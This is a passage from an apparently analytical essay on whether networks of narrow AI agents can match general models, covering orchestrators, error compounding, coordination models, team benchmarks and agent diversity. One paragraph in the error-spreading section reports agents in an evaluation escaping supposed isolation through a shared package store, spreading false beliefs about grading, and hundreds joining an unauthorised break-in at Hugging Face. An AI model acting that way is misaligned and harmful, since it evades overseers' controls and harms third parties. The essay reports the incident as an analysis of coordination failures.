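Suppose the search agent bids 2, the document agent 5, the code agent 8 and a writing agent 9, and a correct report earns 10. Each agent pays its own bid and receives the next agent's, so the search agent pays 2 and receives 5. The writing agent pays 9 and receives the 10 for the report, so all four make a profit. If the report is wrong, the writing agent loses 9 and the others keep their gains. But writing agents that accept bad material eventually go bankrupt, leaving those that act only when the material is good. An agent that produces bad material then can't sell it, so losses gradually move back to the agent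 that made the mistake.

Agents also pay rent from time to time, and those that run out of money leave the market. Their replacements include altered copies of the richest agent and corrected versions of agents that failed. The first time a new agent is eligible to act, it bids slightly more than its competitors, which guarantees it one trial. Its bid never changes after that. Agents that bid more than their work earns go bankrupt, while those that bid less make money and produce copies that outbid them. Bids therefore approach the value of acting at each point, although no agent calculates that value.

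The proof of this result assumes that the same situations recur. Prices can therefore improve coverage of familiar tasks, but they contain little information about kinds of tasks the network has never handled.

The payment rule comes from earlier work on machine learning. In the 1980s, John Holland's "bucket brigade" passed credit backwards along chains of simple if-then rules. Eric Baum's "Hayek machine" of the 1990s added property rights and competition for wealth, and learned to solve block-stacking puzzles. It is named after Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people. Baum's agents were strictly narrow, since a rule for moving blocks can do nothing else, but the problems they solved were narrow too. Qi and colleagues replaced the rules with a language model, which let them attempt much harder tasks but made the agents far less narrow.

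Their finance test closely resembles the report example. Each agent could use only one tool, such as a search of company filings or of the web. After practising on 30 questions, the network raised its score on 20 test questions from 45% to 60%, a gain of only three questions. Its mean score was 52.5%. A single agent with the same model and all the tools scored 45%, and a debate between agents scored 50%.

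The best-known result is also weaker than it looks. On competition mathematics, a network of agents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run, but its mean was 43.9%, well below the 51.9% scored by one unrestricted agent. On chip design, the network beat a single agent using the same model by about 9%.

The auction contributed less than the way agents changed over time. Without the auction, the mean finance score fell from 52.5% to 48.0%, a drop of less than one question. It fell to 33.5% without copies of successful agents and to 26.0% without corrected versions of failed ones.

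Qi and colleagues also tested whether an agent with all four tools would take over the finance market. It multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single agent while the specialists kept multiplying. Its instructions had become a long list of general cautions, while the specialists' instructions had come to address a few common mistakes precisely. This is good evidence that focused instructions can compete with broad ones. But every agent used the same underlying model, so the test provides little evidence on whether narrow models can compete with general ones.

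Specialisation sometimes declined on scientific questions. The network solved an early problem in ten steps using five roles, with a separate verifier checking the work. It solved a later problem in three steps, and by then the reasoning agent had learned to do many of the verifier's checks itself.

*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports tests of groups of 10 to 17 agents so far. It describes plans to compare such groups with a stronger single model, and with a single model given more time, using the same amount of computing power.

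### Whether the orchestrator supplies the generality

If only a generally capable agent can split an unfamiliar task well, the general capability may belong to that agent, the orchestrator, rather than to the network. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues warn in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* that a fully general orchestrator with access to everything would recreate the single all-purpose system at a higher level.

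If orchestration required the most capable agent in the network, small orchestrators should do badly. Researchers have tested this indirectly by using reinforcement learning to train small orchestrators to direct stronger models. The orchestrator tries different choices and receives a reward for correct answers, often with a penalty for cost. The other models do not change.

Su and colleagues' Orchestrator-8B has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that give a rough measure of a model's size. It could call GPT-5, several smaller general models, specialised mathematics and coding models, a search engine and a code interpreter. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, it scored 37.1%, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5 with search and code. It also cost less than a third as much, and it beat GPT-5 by two to three points on two other benchmarks. (On one of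 these, GPT-5's published score is higher than either result, but Su and colleagues could not reproduce it.)

Before the extra training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 4.7% with only basic tools and 30.6% when it could call other models. Training raised the score to 37.1%, so access to other models accounts for about four fifths of the total gain.

GPT-5 scored 21.2% as an untrained orchestrator, much worse than it did alone, because it sent most of the work to the smaller GPT-5-mini. Orchestration therefore seems to be partly a separate skill, which a small model can learn even if a more capable one lacks it.

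The table compares three trained orchestrators with the best single model tested in each study. The scores come from different benchmarks, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Orchestrator | Parameters | Models it directed | Network's score | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator-8B | 8 billion | GPT-5, smaller general models and specialists | 37.1 | 35.1 (GPT-5 with tools) |
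| Puppeteer, small models | 70 billion | Six models of 3–14 billion parameters | 63.2 | 42.1 (Llama 3.1 8B, no tools) |
| Puppeteer, large models | 70 billion | Eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo | 77.3 | 58.6 (GPT-4 Turbo, no tools) |
| ParaManager | 4 billion | Three models of 20–30 billion parameters | 70.5 | 66.9 (GPT-OSS-20B, majority of eight answers) |
| ParaManager, new models | 4 billion | Three larger models not used in training | 86.5 | 84.9 (Gemini 2.5 Flash, majority of eight answers) |

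Dang and colleagues' Puppeteer has the largest leads over single models, but only its agents had tools. Its orchestrator has the narrow job of choosing which agent acts next, but it started from a 70-billion-parameter model, several times larger than anything in the small group. Training the orchestrator raised the large group's average from 68.9 to 77.3 but the small group's only from 62.7 to 63.2. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that the existing pool of agents limits any improvement because their skills stay fixed.

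Yuan and colleagues' ParaManager is a better test of task splitting, because it divides problems into parts and can send out up to four at once. It is much smaller than the models it directs, and it still worked when the researchers replaced all of them. But it first learned from examples produced by a 30-billion-parameter model, and a separate 20-billion-parameter model writes the final answers. When every agent used the same model, the score fell to 65.5, below the best single model's score. Even with all three models, ParaManager did not beat the best of them on coding.

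Other recent systems use small orchestrators or share the planning. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) reports state-of-the-art results from a 7-billion-parameter model that directs frontier models. The coordinator in *TRINITY* (2025) can assign another model to be the "Thinker", which plans and splits the task. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains task splitting more directly by rewarding the orchestrator for plans that are well formed and feasible.

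These results show that an orchestrator can be much weaker than the agents it directs, but not that narrow agents are enough, because the orchestrators and most of the agents doing the work began as general language models. An orchestrator that can send a whole question to GPT-5 may never need to split it, and GPT-5 may recover from a badly worded request. A network of strictly narrow agents would have no general model to fall back on.

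### When splitting is easier than solving

One reply to the objection is that choosing an agent is often easier than doing its work. A receptionist can send a patient with a broken wrist to the right department without being able to set bones. The small orchestrators support this, but splitting a task can take more knowledge than choosing an agent. To request information about the retailer's debts, an orchestrator must know that debts affect whether profits will last. For familiar work, it can follow a template written by someone who knows this, which helps coverage, but there is no template for an unfamiliar task.

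Hyland and colleagues suggest limiting each orchestrator to a narrow routing job, having several independent orchestrators check one another, and sending critical decisions to people. For example, one orchestrator could identify a financial question and pass it to another that handles only financial reports. With three layers and ten options at each, a network could reach 1,000 specialists without any orchestrator comparing more than ten. If each choice were right 95% of the time, 86% of tasks would reach the right specialist. This design suits tasks that belong to one field, but a financial report that also depends on employment law and shipping routes would need an orchestrator that can identify how the fields connect.

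Prices may also convey information that no single agent has, as Hayek argued. Economy of Minds gives this some support, because its agents formed useful chains of work without any one agent directing the whole process. But Qi and colleagues had already divided some of the work by creating planners, executors and verifiers, and the prices became useful only after repeated practice. Such a market can find a better way to divide a new task, but only if it can first practice on similar tasks where failure is acceptable.

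Whichever method a network uses, it must be able to find the skills its agents have. In the earlier example with 100 skills, leaving ten out of the directory would reduce coverage as much as not having them. A directory also needs evidence of how well agents perform, since agents' forecasts of their own performance can be badly wrong.

The network also needs an agent that can divide a task into parts other agents can complete, even if it could not complete the task itself, and some agent must be able to tell whether the combined result answers the original request. Templates and past prices can make both possible for familiar tasks, so a network of narrow agents could cover a broad range of them. For unfamiliar tasks, the network needs either an agent that understands how the parts fit together or enough trial and error to find out.

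## What coordination costs and how errors spread

Even when every part of a task reaches a suitable agent, small error rates can make a long task likely to fail. Suppose 20 agents work in sequence, each does its step correctly 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chain succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95^20). A 90% success rate would require each agent to be right about 99.5% of the time.

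### Checks between steps

A checker that fixes four out of five mistakes raises each step's success rate to 99% and the chain's to 82%. But checkers can also introduce errors. If this one also spoiled one correct step in a hundred, the chain would succeed only 67% of the time.

Checking each step can reduce the work a network has to repeat. Suppose a checker catches every mistake but can only ask for the work to be redone. If it checks only the final result, the network must run the whole chain 2.8 times on average, or 56 steps, compared with about 21 if it checks every step. Mistakes also tend to be easier to catch early. If the document agent in the retailer example reads thousands as millions, anyone who compares the figure with the filing will see the mistake. Once the code agent has calculated trends from that figure and the orchestrator has explained them, the report may be internally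 consistent despite the error.

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer based a theory of production on the same multiplication. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, output depends on the product of the workers' reliabilities, so one careless worker lowers the value of everyone else's work, and reliable workers are worth most alongside other reliable workers. In the 20-step chain, raising one agent's reliability from 95% to 99% adds 1.5 percentage points to the success rate if the other agents are at 95%, but 3.3 points if they are at 99%.

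This is a problem for Tomašev and colleagues' economic argument for specialists, which is that businesses will buy cheap agents that are good enough. An agent that is right 95% of the time may be good enough for a single job, but a long chain of such agents will usually fail unless something checks their work. Some tasks can tolerate errors, though. For example, a report is still useful if it misspells a director's name.

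### Competence and coordination

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, Google DeepMind, October 2026) uses a milder version of Kremer's idea, in which a weak skill holds a group back without ruining its work. The model separates competence, or how good the members are at the work itself, from coordination, or how well they work together as the group grows.

Suppose the work requires coding and writing. If a group's members average a at coding and b at writing, its competence is the harmonic mean of the two:

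L = 2/(1/a + 1/b).

A coder with skills of (9, 1) and a writer with skills of (1, 9) each score only 1.8, because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower number. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills, so it scores 5. Imas, Koh and Legg call this gain "mosaic intelligence". A generalist with skills of (3, 3) would score 3, beating either specialist alone, but a team of such generalists would also score 3 because adding copies doesn't change the average.

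The gain is large partly because there are only two skills. With ten skills and ten specialists, each with a 9 in one skill and a 1 in the rest, the team scores 1.8, compared with 1.1 for each specialist alone. The model averages each skill over all the members, as if everyone did some of everything. In a network that sends each task to the right agent, it wouldn't matter that the other nine are bad at it, so the model probably understates what many specialists gain from good routing.

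Coordination determines how output changes with size. In a group of m members, the output of each is

L × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y* − 1),

where φ sets how much the group gains by dividing the work and y* measures how well its members coordinate. The middle factor rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last factor combines the benefit of building on colleagues' work with the cost of dividing attention among them. If y* is below 1, this factor shrinks as the group grows, so output per member peaks at a size of

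φ/(1 − y*) − 1.

Imas, Koh and Legg set φ to 1.75 and y* to 0.75, which gives a best team size of six. A coder working alone produces 3.6 units, while each member of a team of six coders produces 5.0. In a team of three coders and three writers, each member produces 13.8. In this example, doubling the mixed team to twelve, well above the best size, reduces output per member by only about 4%.

More skilled members produce more in a group of any size, but only better coordination raises the best size, because competence does not appear in the formula for it. With a y* of 0.9 the best size is between 16 and 17, and with 0.97 it is about 57. When y* is above 1, output per member keeps rising as the group grows. Good coordination can also make up for a lack of complementary skills. A team of 34 of the (3, 3) generalists with a y* of 0.95 would produce about as much per member as the six specialists.

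The model also includes coordinators, which score only 1 at both coding and writing but have a y* of 0.97. Adding one to the mixed team of six raises its total output from 83 to 91. A test of individual task skills would rank the coordinator last, which is another reason tests of single agents are a poor guide to what a network can do.

All these numbers follow from assumptions, not measurements. Imas, Koh and Legg describe their formula for output as "a little 'ad hoc'" and say that their scenarios are not forecasts. They leave open whether AI agents will ever have a y* above 1.

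AI agents might coordinate better than people. People have limited attention, find much of what they know hard to put into words, and have their own careers to consider. Copies of one AI model can share their complete working state, such as an entire codebase, and pursue the same objective. But this advantage applies mainly to agents that run the same model. A protein model and a language model, for example, can't share their internal states this way.

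### What happens when a team replaces a single agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured some of these costs directly. They compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks. (They added two of the benchmarks in a 2026 revision.)

Kim and colleagues tested a single agent and four kinds of team. Independent agents worked apart, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. In decentralised teams, the agents debated. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and also let agents message each other directly. Kim and colleagues kept the prompts and tools the same and matched the total reasoning budget, so the members of a team had to share what a single agent could use alone.

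The table shows the average success rate of single agents and the best and worst changes Kim and colleagues report for teams. The changes are relative, so a rise from 35% to 63% counts as a gain of about 81%.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
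| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Across all six benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%. Kim and colleagues attribute the two extremes to how easily the tasks divide into separate parts. In the financial work, one agent could study news and regulation while a second read company filings and a third assessed operations, and an orchestrator then combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory,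 although every agent could already see the inventory. The two benchmarks score almost the same on the study's complexity scale (0.41 and 0.42 out of 1), so difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference.

Centralised teams also took an average of 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for single agents, and achieved about a third as much success per token. Teams and single agents had nearly the same success rates, so the matched budget can't have included all the tokens the teams used.

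### How errors spread through a team

Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" factor of 17.2 for independent teams, which have no central check, and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures are estimates, from records of each run, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The figure of 17.2 is puzzling because independent agents don't communicate and the study recorded no coordination failures among them. *Organizing Intelligence* repeats it as the factor by which uncoordinated agents amplify earlier errors, which goes beyond what Kim and colleagues measured.

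Their counts of particular mistakes are better evidence that checks help. The rate of overlooking something already established was 16–25% for single agents, depending on the configuration, 24% for independent teams and 8% for centralised ones. But more communication did not always help. Coordination failures, such as misread messages, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones, where agents could also message each other directly.

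Overall, teams with some form of checking made 23% fewer factual errors than single agents, a much smaller reduction than the imagined checker's, which caught four out of five mistakes. If checks removed 23% of the mistakes at each step, the 20-step chain would succeed 45% of the time instead of 36%.

Messages can also spread a false belief through a network. *Organizing Intelligence* describes a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, found a shared store of software packages and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages based on false beliefs about how the evaluation would grade them. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Imas, Koh and Legg present this as a breakdown that can follow when agents interact without tight control.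 The agents seem to have coordinated rather well, though they lacked a reliable check on what they told each other, and good coordination let more of them act on the mistake.

### When a single agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of tasks. Above that level there is less left to gain, but the overhead of working together remains. They later added two benchmarks, and 15 of the 16 new combinations of model and benchmark fitted the rule. If the rule is right, teams of copies will become less useful on any fixed set of tasks as models improve.

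However, the averages in the table include exceptions to the threshold in both directions. Decentralised teams gained a little on Workbench, where single agents already succeeded 63% of the time, and teams gained almost nothing on Terminal-Bench, where single agents succeeded 34% of the time. The statistical evidence for the threshold is also weaker than it looks. The threshold comes from an interaction between single agents' success and the number of agents, which is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues also cite a related result that remains significant, but it shows only that teams do better on tasks that single agents also do better on.

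The full statistical model explains a modest share of the variation in success rates, with an R² of 0.373 on configurations held back from the fitting. A much simpler version, which uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, has an R² of 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The full model is better at choosing between arrangements, and it picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. But it predicts success rates poorly on benchmarks it was not fitted to.

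### Equal budgets and team size

Outside such controlled studies, teams usually use more computation than single agents, which makes them look better than they are. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of team and limited the number of tokens each system could use for thinking. The questions required several facts in sequence, such as where the director of a particular film was born.

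With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% across models and question sets, and the best kind of team, a debate, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000, the single agent scored 42.6% and the best team 42.3%. Teams did better at the smallest budget, 100 tokens, but that is too little for useful reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on the harder question set, where debate beat the ordinary single agent by three to five points at every budget from 500 tokens up. Prompting the single agent to think for longer closed part of this gap.

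Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument. Let C be everything a single agent knows about a problem, Y the correct answer and M the messages that a team passes on instead. Because the messages are made from C, they can't contain more information about the answer than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An ideal reader of C would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. But real models are not ideal readers, and when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones, a team working in sequence did better than the single agent, perhaps because splitting the problem into steps helped the team filter out the noise.

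Their error analysis shows that a correct answer can be lost in a handover. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential team got wrong. In 23 of these, the team had found the right answer in its working but left it out of its final response. The single agent made the same mistake in 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the team in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*. They gave between one and eight copies of a model different personalities and had them discuss exam questions for three rounds. As the team grew, performance with large models often rose to a peak and then fell, while performance with small models only fell. Bigger teams produce longer conversations, which models handle badly, so the researchers tested whether length explained the peak. They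 added filler text until all teams' conversations were equally long, and the peak remained.

The evidence for an inverted U is thin, however. Each point for a subject comes from 17 questions asked three times. In the test with filler text, accuracy in abstract algebra fell from 73% with four agents to 65% with eight, a difference of four answers out of 51. Li and colleagues also claim the inverted U only for systems in which at least two team sizes do as well as a single agent, so part of the pattern comes from the definition. One large model's results in philosophy showed the opposite pattern, falling and then partly recovering. The decline in logical subjects is more convincing, with one model losing 27 percentage points between one agent and eight.

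Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents on Terminal-Bench and found that performance peaked at five. Kim and colleagues found almost no benefit from teams on the same benchmark. The results probably differ because Sander and colleagues let costs grow roughly in line with team size and used many of the extra agents to test and approve the work. Their results suggest that checks can be worth the extra cost, but not that a team is a better use of a fixed budget.

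Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, found that tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight. Total token use kept rising with team size, and neither figure measures the quality of the work. Their design, in which specialists communicate mainly through a coordinator, completed 86% of the required functions in a set of web applications. A standard coding agent, Claude Code, completed 82% with about as many tokens and in less time.

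### What 10,000 agents can do

Comparisons at equal budgets leave out speed, which is often the main reason for using a team. In *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the OpenAI researcher, Brown discusses how 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. A single agent at the same average speed would have needed about a century to produce as many tokens. Brown describes teams as a way to do more thinking in parallel. He considers this less efficient than one agent's thinking, because no agent has all the context, but very effective if done well.

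According to *Organizing Intelligence*, Brown attributes less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination among agents and the rest to the abilities of single agents. *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, 许's Chinese summary of the interview, reports a narrower claim, that the multi-agent system contributed at most 10% to the Navier–Stokes result, which Brown credits mainly to a very strong general model. Either way, the figure is an insider's rough estimate, and it is hard to interpret because one agent could not have finished the work in any useful time.

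The scale also far exceeds that of the controlled studies. The 10,000 agents averaged 13 million tokens each, while Kim and colleagues' systems averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Small experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how large networks behave.

### Whether the results apply to narrow agents

Nearly all this evidence comes from teams of general models working on tasks that one model can attempt alone. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their agents share the same base models and differ only in size and role. Li and colleagues list their use of identical models as a limitation. Such teams can gain from parallel work or checking, but they lack what Imas, Koh and Legg call mosaic intelligence.

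If none of the narrow agents can do a task alone, each has a success rate of zero, so any success they have together is a gain. Tran and Kiela's inequality also matters less here, because it assumes that one agent could have the whole context. If a hospital's agent may read patient records and an insurer's agent may read policies, but neither may read both, no single agent has the whole context. An agent also gains little from being given information it can't use, such as a scan it can't read.

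This is a good reason not to treat the studies as evidence against networks of narrow agents, but it is not evidence that such networks work. Some coordination problems could be worse in these networks, because a narrow agent is less likely to detect that its input makes no sense. In other cases, coordination could be easier. A narrow program that takes two numbers and returns a third doesn't need a discussion, and a fixed format leaves little room for misunderstanding.

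Training may also reduce coordination costs. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* notes that developers often coordinate agents today by giving them fixed roles, and expects this to change as tasks grow longer. Progress may be slow because OpenAI researchers find that agents trained together easily settle into working separately, according to *Organizing Intelligence*.

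Dividing a task among specialists raises the success rate only if their greater accuracy outweighs the errors introduced by handovers. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must be done correctly. A general agent that does each step correctly 90% of the time completes 12% of tasks. Twenty specialists, each doing one step correctly 98% of the time, complete 37% if each of the 19 handovers between them loses something essential 3% of the time. If four specialists can each do five steps with the same reliability, there are only three handovers and the success rate rises to 61%. If the 20 specialists' handovers fail more than about 9% of the time, they do worse than the general agent.

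A network of narrow agents can therefore do long tasks reliably only if the tasks separate into parts that need few exchanges between agents, something checks the results between steps, and specialisation improves the work more than handovers degrade it. The checks must also be able to catch the mistakes the agents make, which is less likely if the checker is a copy of the worker and tends to make the same mistakes.

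These conditions are easier to meet for coverage than for adaptability, because developers can learn from repeated tasks which details each handover must include and which mistakes to look for. With a new kind of task, nobody may yet know what a correct intermediate result looks like.

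## How much differences between agents matter

Differences between agents can help a network in two ways. Agents with different skills can together do more kinds of tasks, as in the capability model. Agents that make different mistakes can correct one another, even if they all have the same skills.

Suppose two agents each get 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and a person checks every question on which they disagree. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of questions, so the person catches 95% of each agent's mistakes. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on about 1.7% of questions, and the person misses about a third of each agent's mistakes. If the two agents always give the same answer, the person catches none of their mistakes.

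### The effective number of agents

Correlation limits larger groups too. Suppose N agents each estimate a retailer's sales for next year, and the network averages their estimates. If each agent's error has a variance of σ² and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the average has a variance of

σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

The average of n independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents, which is how many independent agents would provide as much information as the group:

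N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it in the 1960s to correct for people in the same cluster giving similar answers.

If the correlation between agents (ρ) is 0.3, ten agents are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above 3.3 (1/ρ). If the correlation is 0.1, ten agents are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, and the limit is ten. So once a group has more than a few agents, making them less alike helps more than adding others of the same kind.

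The formula is exact for averages but can be a poor guide to majority votes. Suppose that each member of a very large group gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right and that the correlation between members is 0.3. If the members are all right or all wrong together on a random 30% of questions and independent on the rest, a majority vote is right on all the independent questions and 60% of the others, or 88% overall. If instead each member has an 87% chance of being right on half of the questions but only a 33% chance on the other half, which are misleading, the majority gets the misleading half wrong and scores 50%, worse than a single member.

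### The Hong–Page theorem

Differences can also help agents search for solutions. In the best-known argument for this, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page concluded that a random team from a diverse population of intelligent agents outperforms a team of the best individual performers.

Their theorem concerns a finite set of possible solutions, exactly one of which is the best. An agent starts at some solution, searches in its own way and stops. The theorem assumes that:

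- an agent never ends up with a worse solution than it started with, and applying the same agent again changes nothing;
- no agent reaches the best solution from every starting point;
- at every solution except the best, some agent can find an improvement;
- one agent has a higher average score than any other.

Under these assumptions, with probability one, there are numbers N and N₁, with N larger than N₁, such that a group of N₁ randomly drawn agents outperforms a group of the best N₁ agents from a randomly drawn pool of N.

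The mathematician Abigail Thompson explains the proof in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) with a die whose six faces stand for six kinds of agent. Fifty throws pick a random team, which almost certainly includes all six kinds. Such a team always reaches the best solution, because whenever one member gets stuck, another can find an improvement. A second team consists of the fifty best agents from a pool picked by 10,000 throws. The best kind will have come up well over a thousand times, so all fifty are copies of it. Fifty copies do no better than one, which sometimes gets stuck, so the random team performs better.

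Thompson objects that this conclusion does little more than restate the assumptions. The assumptions guarantee that all the kinds together always succeed and that the best kind alone sometimes fails. The theorem doesn't cover teams that include only some of the kinds, and an employer who wanted to apply it would need identical copies of the job applicants. Thompson also found a counterexample to the original version of the theorem, which fails if two solutions can have the same value.

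The objection about cloning is weaker for software, because a developer can easily fill a team with copies of the top-ranked model. But the assumption that copies add nothing fits language models poorly. They usually choose words partly at random, so two copies can give different answers.

### When diversity beats ability

Hong and Page's simulation supports their claim better than the theorem does. They arranged 2,000 solutions in a circle and gave each a random value. Each agent had three jump lengths between 1 and 12, and moved whenever a jump led to a higher value. The agents took turns, each starting where the last had stopped. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation with teams of nine in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). Random teams had a small but reliable advantage, averaging 94.8 against 92.5 for teams of the best agents and winning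 in 97.6% of 1,000 runs.

Thompson attributed Hong and Page's result to randomness, because teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than typical random teams. Grim and colleagues reply that this measure doesn't closely track how many different jumps a team has. When they built teams with as many different jumps as possible, those teams clearly beat random ones. They add that Page and another of Thompson's critics, Kuehn, had already answered other parts of his case, for example with a tie-breaking rule that repairs the theorem.

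A replication in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (Reijula and Kuorikoski, 2022) helps explain why the random teams won. Nearly half of them had all twelve possible jumps, and only 13% lacked more than two, so they could search almost exhaustively. They won by having more of the possible jumps, which is closer to the capability model than to the cancelling of errors.

The best agents in this simulation were also not experts in the ordinary sense, because the values were random and an agent that did well on one circle was no more likely than any other to do well on the next. Grim and colleagues therefore made the circles smoother by setting random values only every few points and joining them with straight lines. The same agents then tended to do well on circle after circle. Once the random values were more than about four points apart on average, teams of the best agents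 scored slightly higher than random teams (0.760 against 0.756 at a spacing of six). At a spacing of eight, random teams scored higher again when agents could jump up to 24 points.

Reijula and Kuorikoski found a similar trade-off when they added a pattern to the circle that agents could follow to higher values with suitable jumps. Teams of the most able agents did better when teams were small and the pattern required few different jumps, while random teams did slightly better when teams were larger and the pattern required more. Research on real groups is also mixed. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity matters more when groups estimate quantities, while individual ability tends to matter more for hard technical problems.

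For an agent network, this suggests that having agents search in different ways helps adaptability more than it helps coverage. On familiar tasks, the network can use the agents with the best track records. On a new kind of task, past success may predict little, so trying several approaches is more useful. But the simulated agents could always tell whether a move was an improvement. A network facing an unfamiliar task may not be able to, and a wider search would then produce more candidates without a way to tell which one to keep.

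### Identical and mixed language models

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of 2 to 16 agents on seven benchmarks, including school mathematics, formal logic and medicine. The agents ran on three small models from different developers: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They either voted once or debated for four rounds. Some groups used one model and others used a mixture. In some groups, each agent also had its own persona, such as a careful logician.

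| Group | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones (vote) | Best accuracy, vote | Best accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 16 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| One model, different personas | 8 | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Different models, no personas | 4 | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% | 77.4% |

Two agents that differed in both model and persona scored 67.7% in the vote, slightly better than the 65.3% scored by sixteen identical agents. Identical groups stopped improving at about four agents and mixed groups at about eight. Personas added almost nothing when all the agents ran the same model, but about five points when the models differed.

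The comparison probably makes mixed groups look better than they are. The scores for one-model groups are averages over the three models, so a mixed group may do better partly because it includes the strongest of them. Comparing mixed groups with sixteen copies of the strongest model would be a harder test. All three models are also small by current standards, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for larger models or for long tasks with tools.

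They also tried to count a group's independent lines of reasoning without knowing the right answers. They turned each agent's reasoning into a vector, so that similar texts pointed in similar directions, and measured how many directions the group covered. On science questions that the agents answered by vote, giving them different personas raised this count from 1.20 to 1.35 but improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Mixing models raised the count only to 1.25 but improved accuracy by 2.5 points. The count therefore seems to reflect differences in style as well as useful differences in reasoning.

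Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied how the effective number of agents changes as a group grows. The effect is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, who found that people pulling together each pull less hard than they do alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna assume that the correlation in a group of N agents is cN^(−β), which turns the earlier formula into

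N_eff = N/(1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)).

Here c sets the level of correlation, and β sets how fast the correlation falls as the group grows. If β is zero, the effective number cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between zero and one, the effective number keeps growing, but ever more slowly. At a β of 0.25, a large group has to become sixteen times as large to double its effective number.

The experiments used groups of up to 30 agents, mostly copies of Qwen2.5-7B, on three sets of questions: 724 hard multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge test (MMLU-Hard), 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions (GPQA Diamond), and 1,017 mathematics problems with numerical answers (GSM-Hard). When the agents debated, β was close to zero on all three sets, and the ceiling was about 1.2 effective agents on each multiple-choice set and 1.8 on the mathematics problems. Values of c and β estimated from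 groups of two, three and five agents predicted the results for groups of 7 to 30 with an average error of 5.5%.

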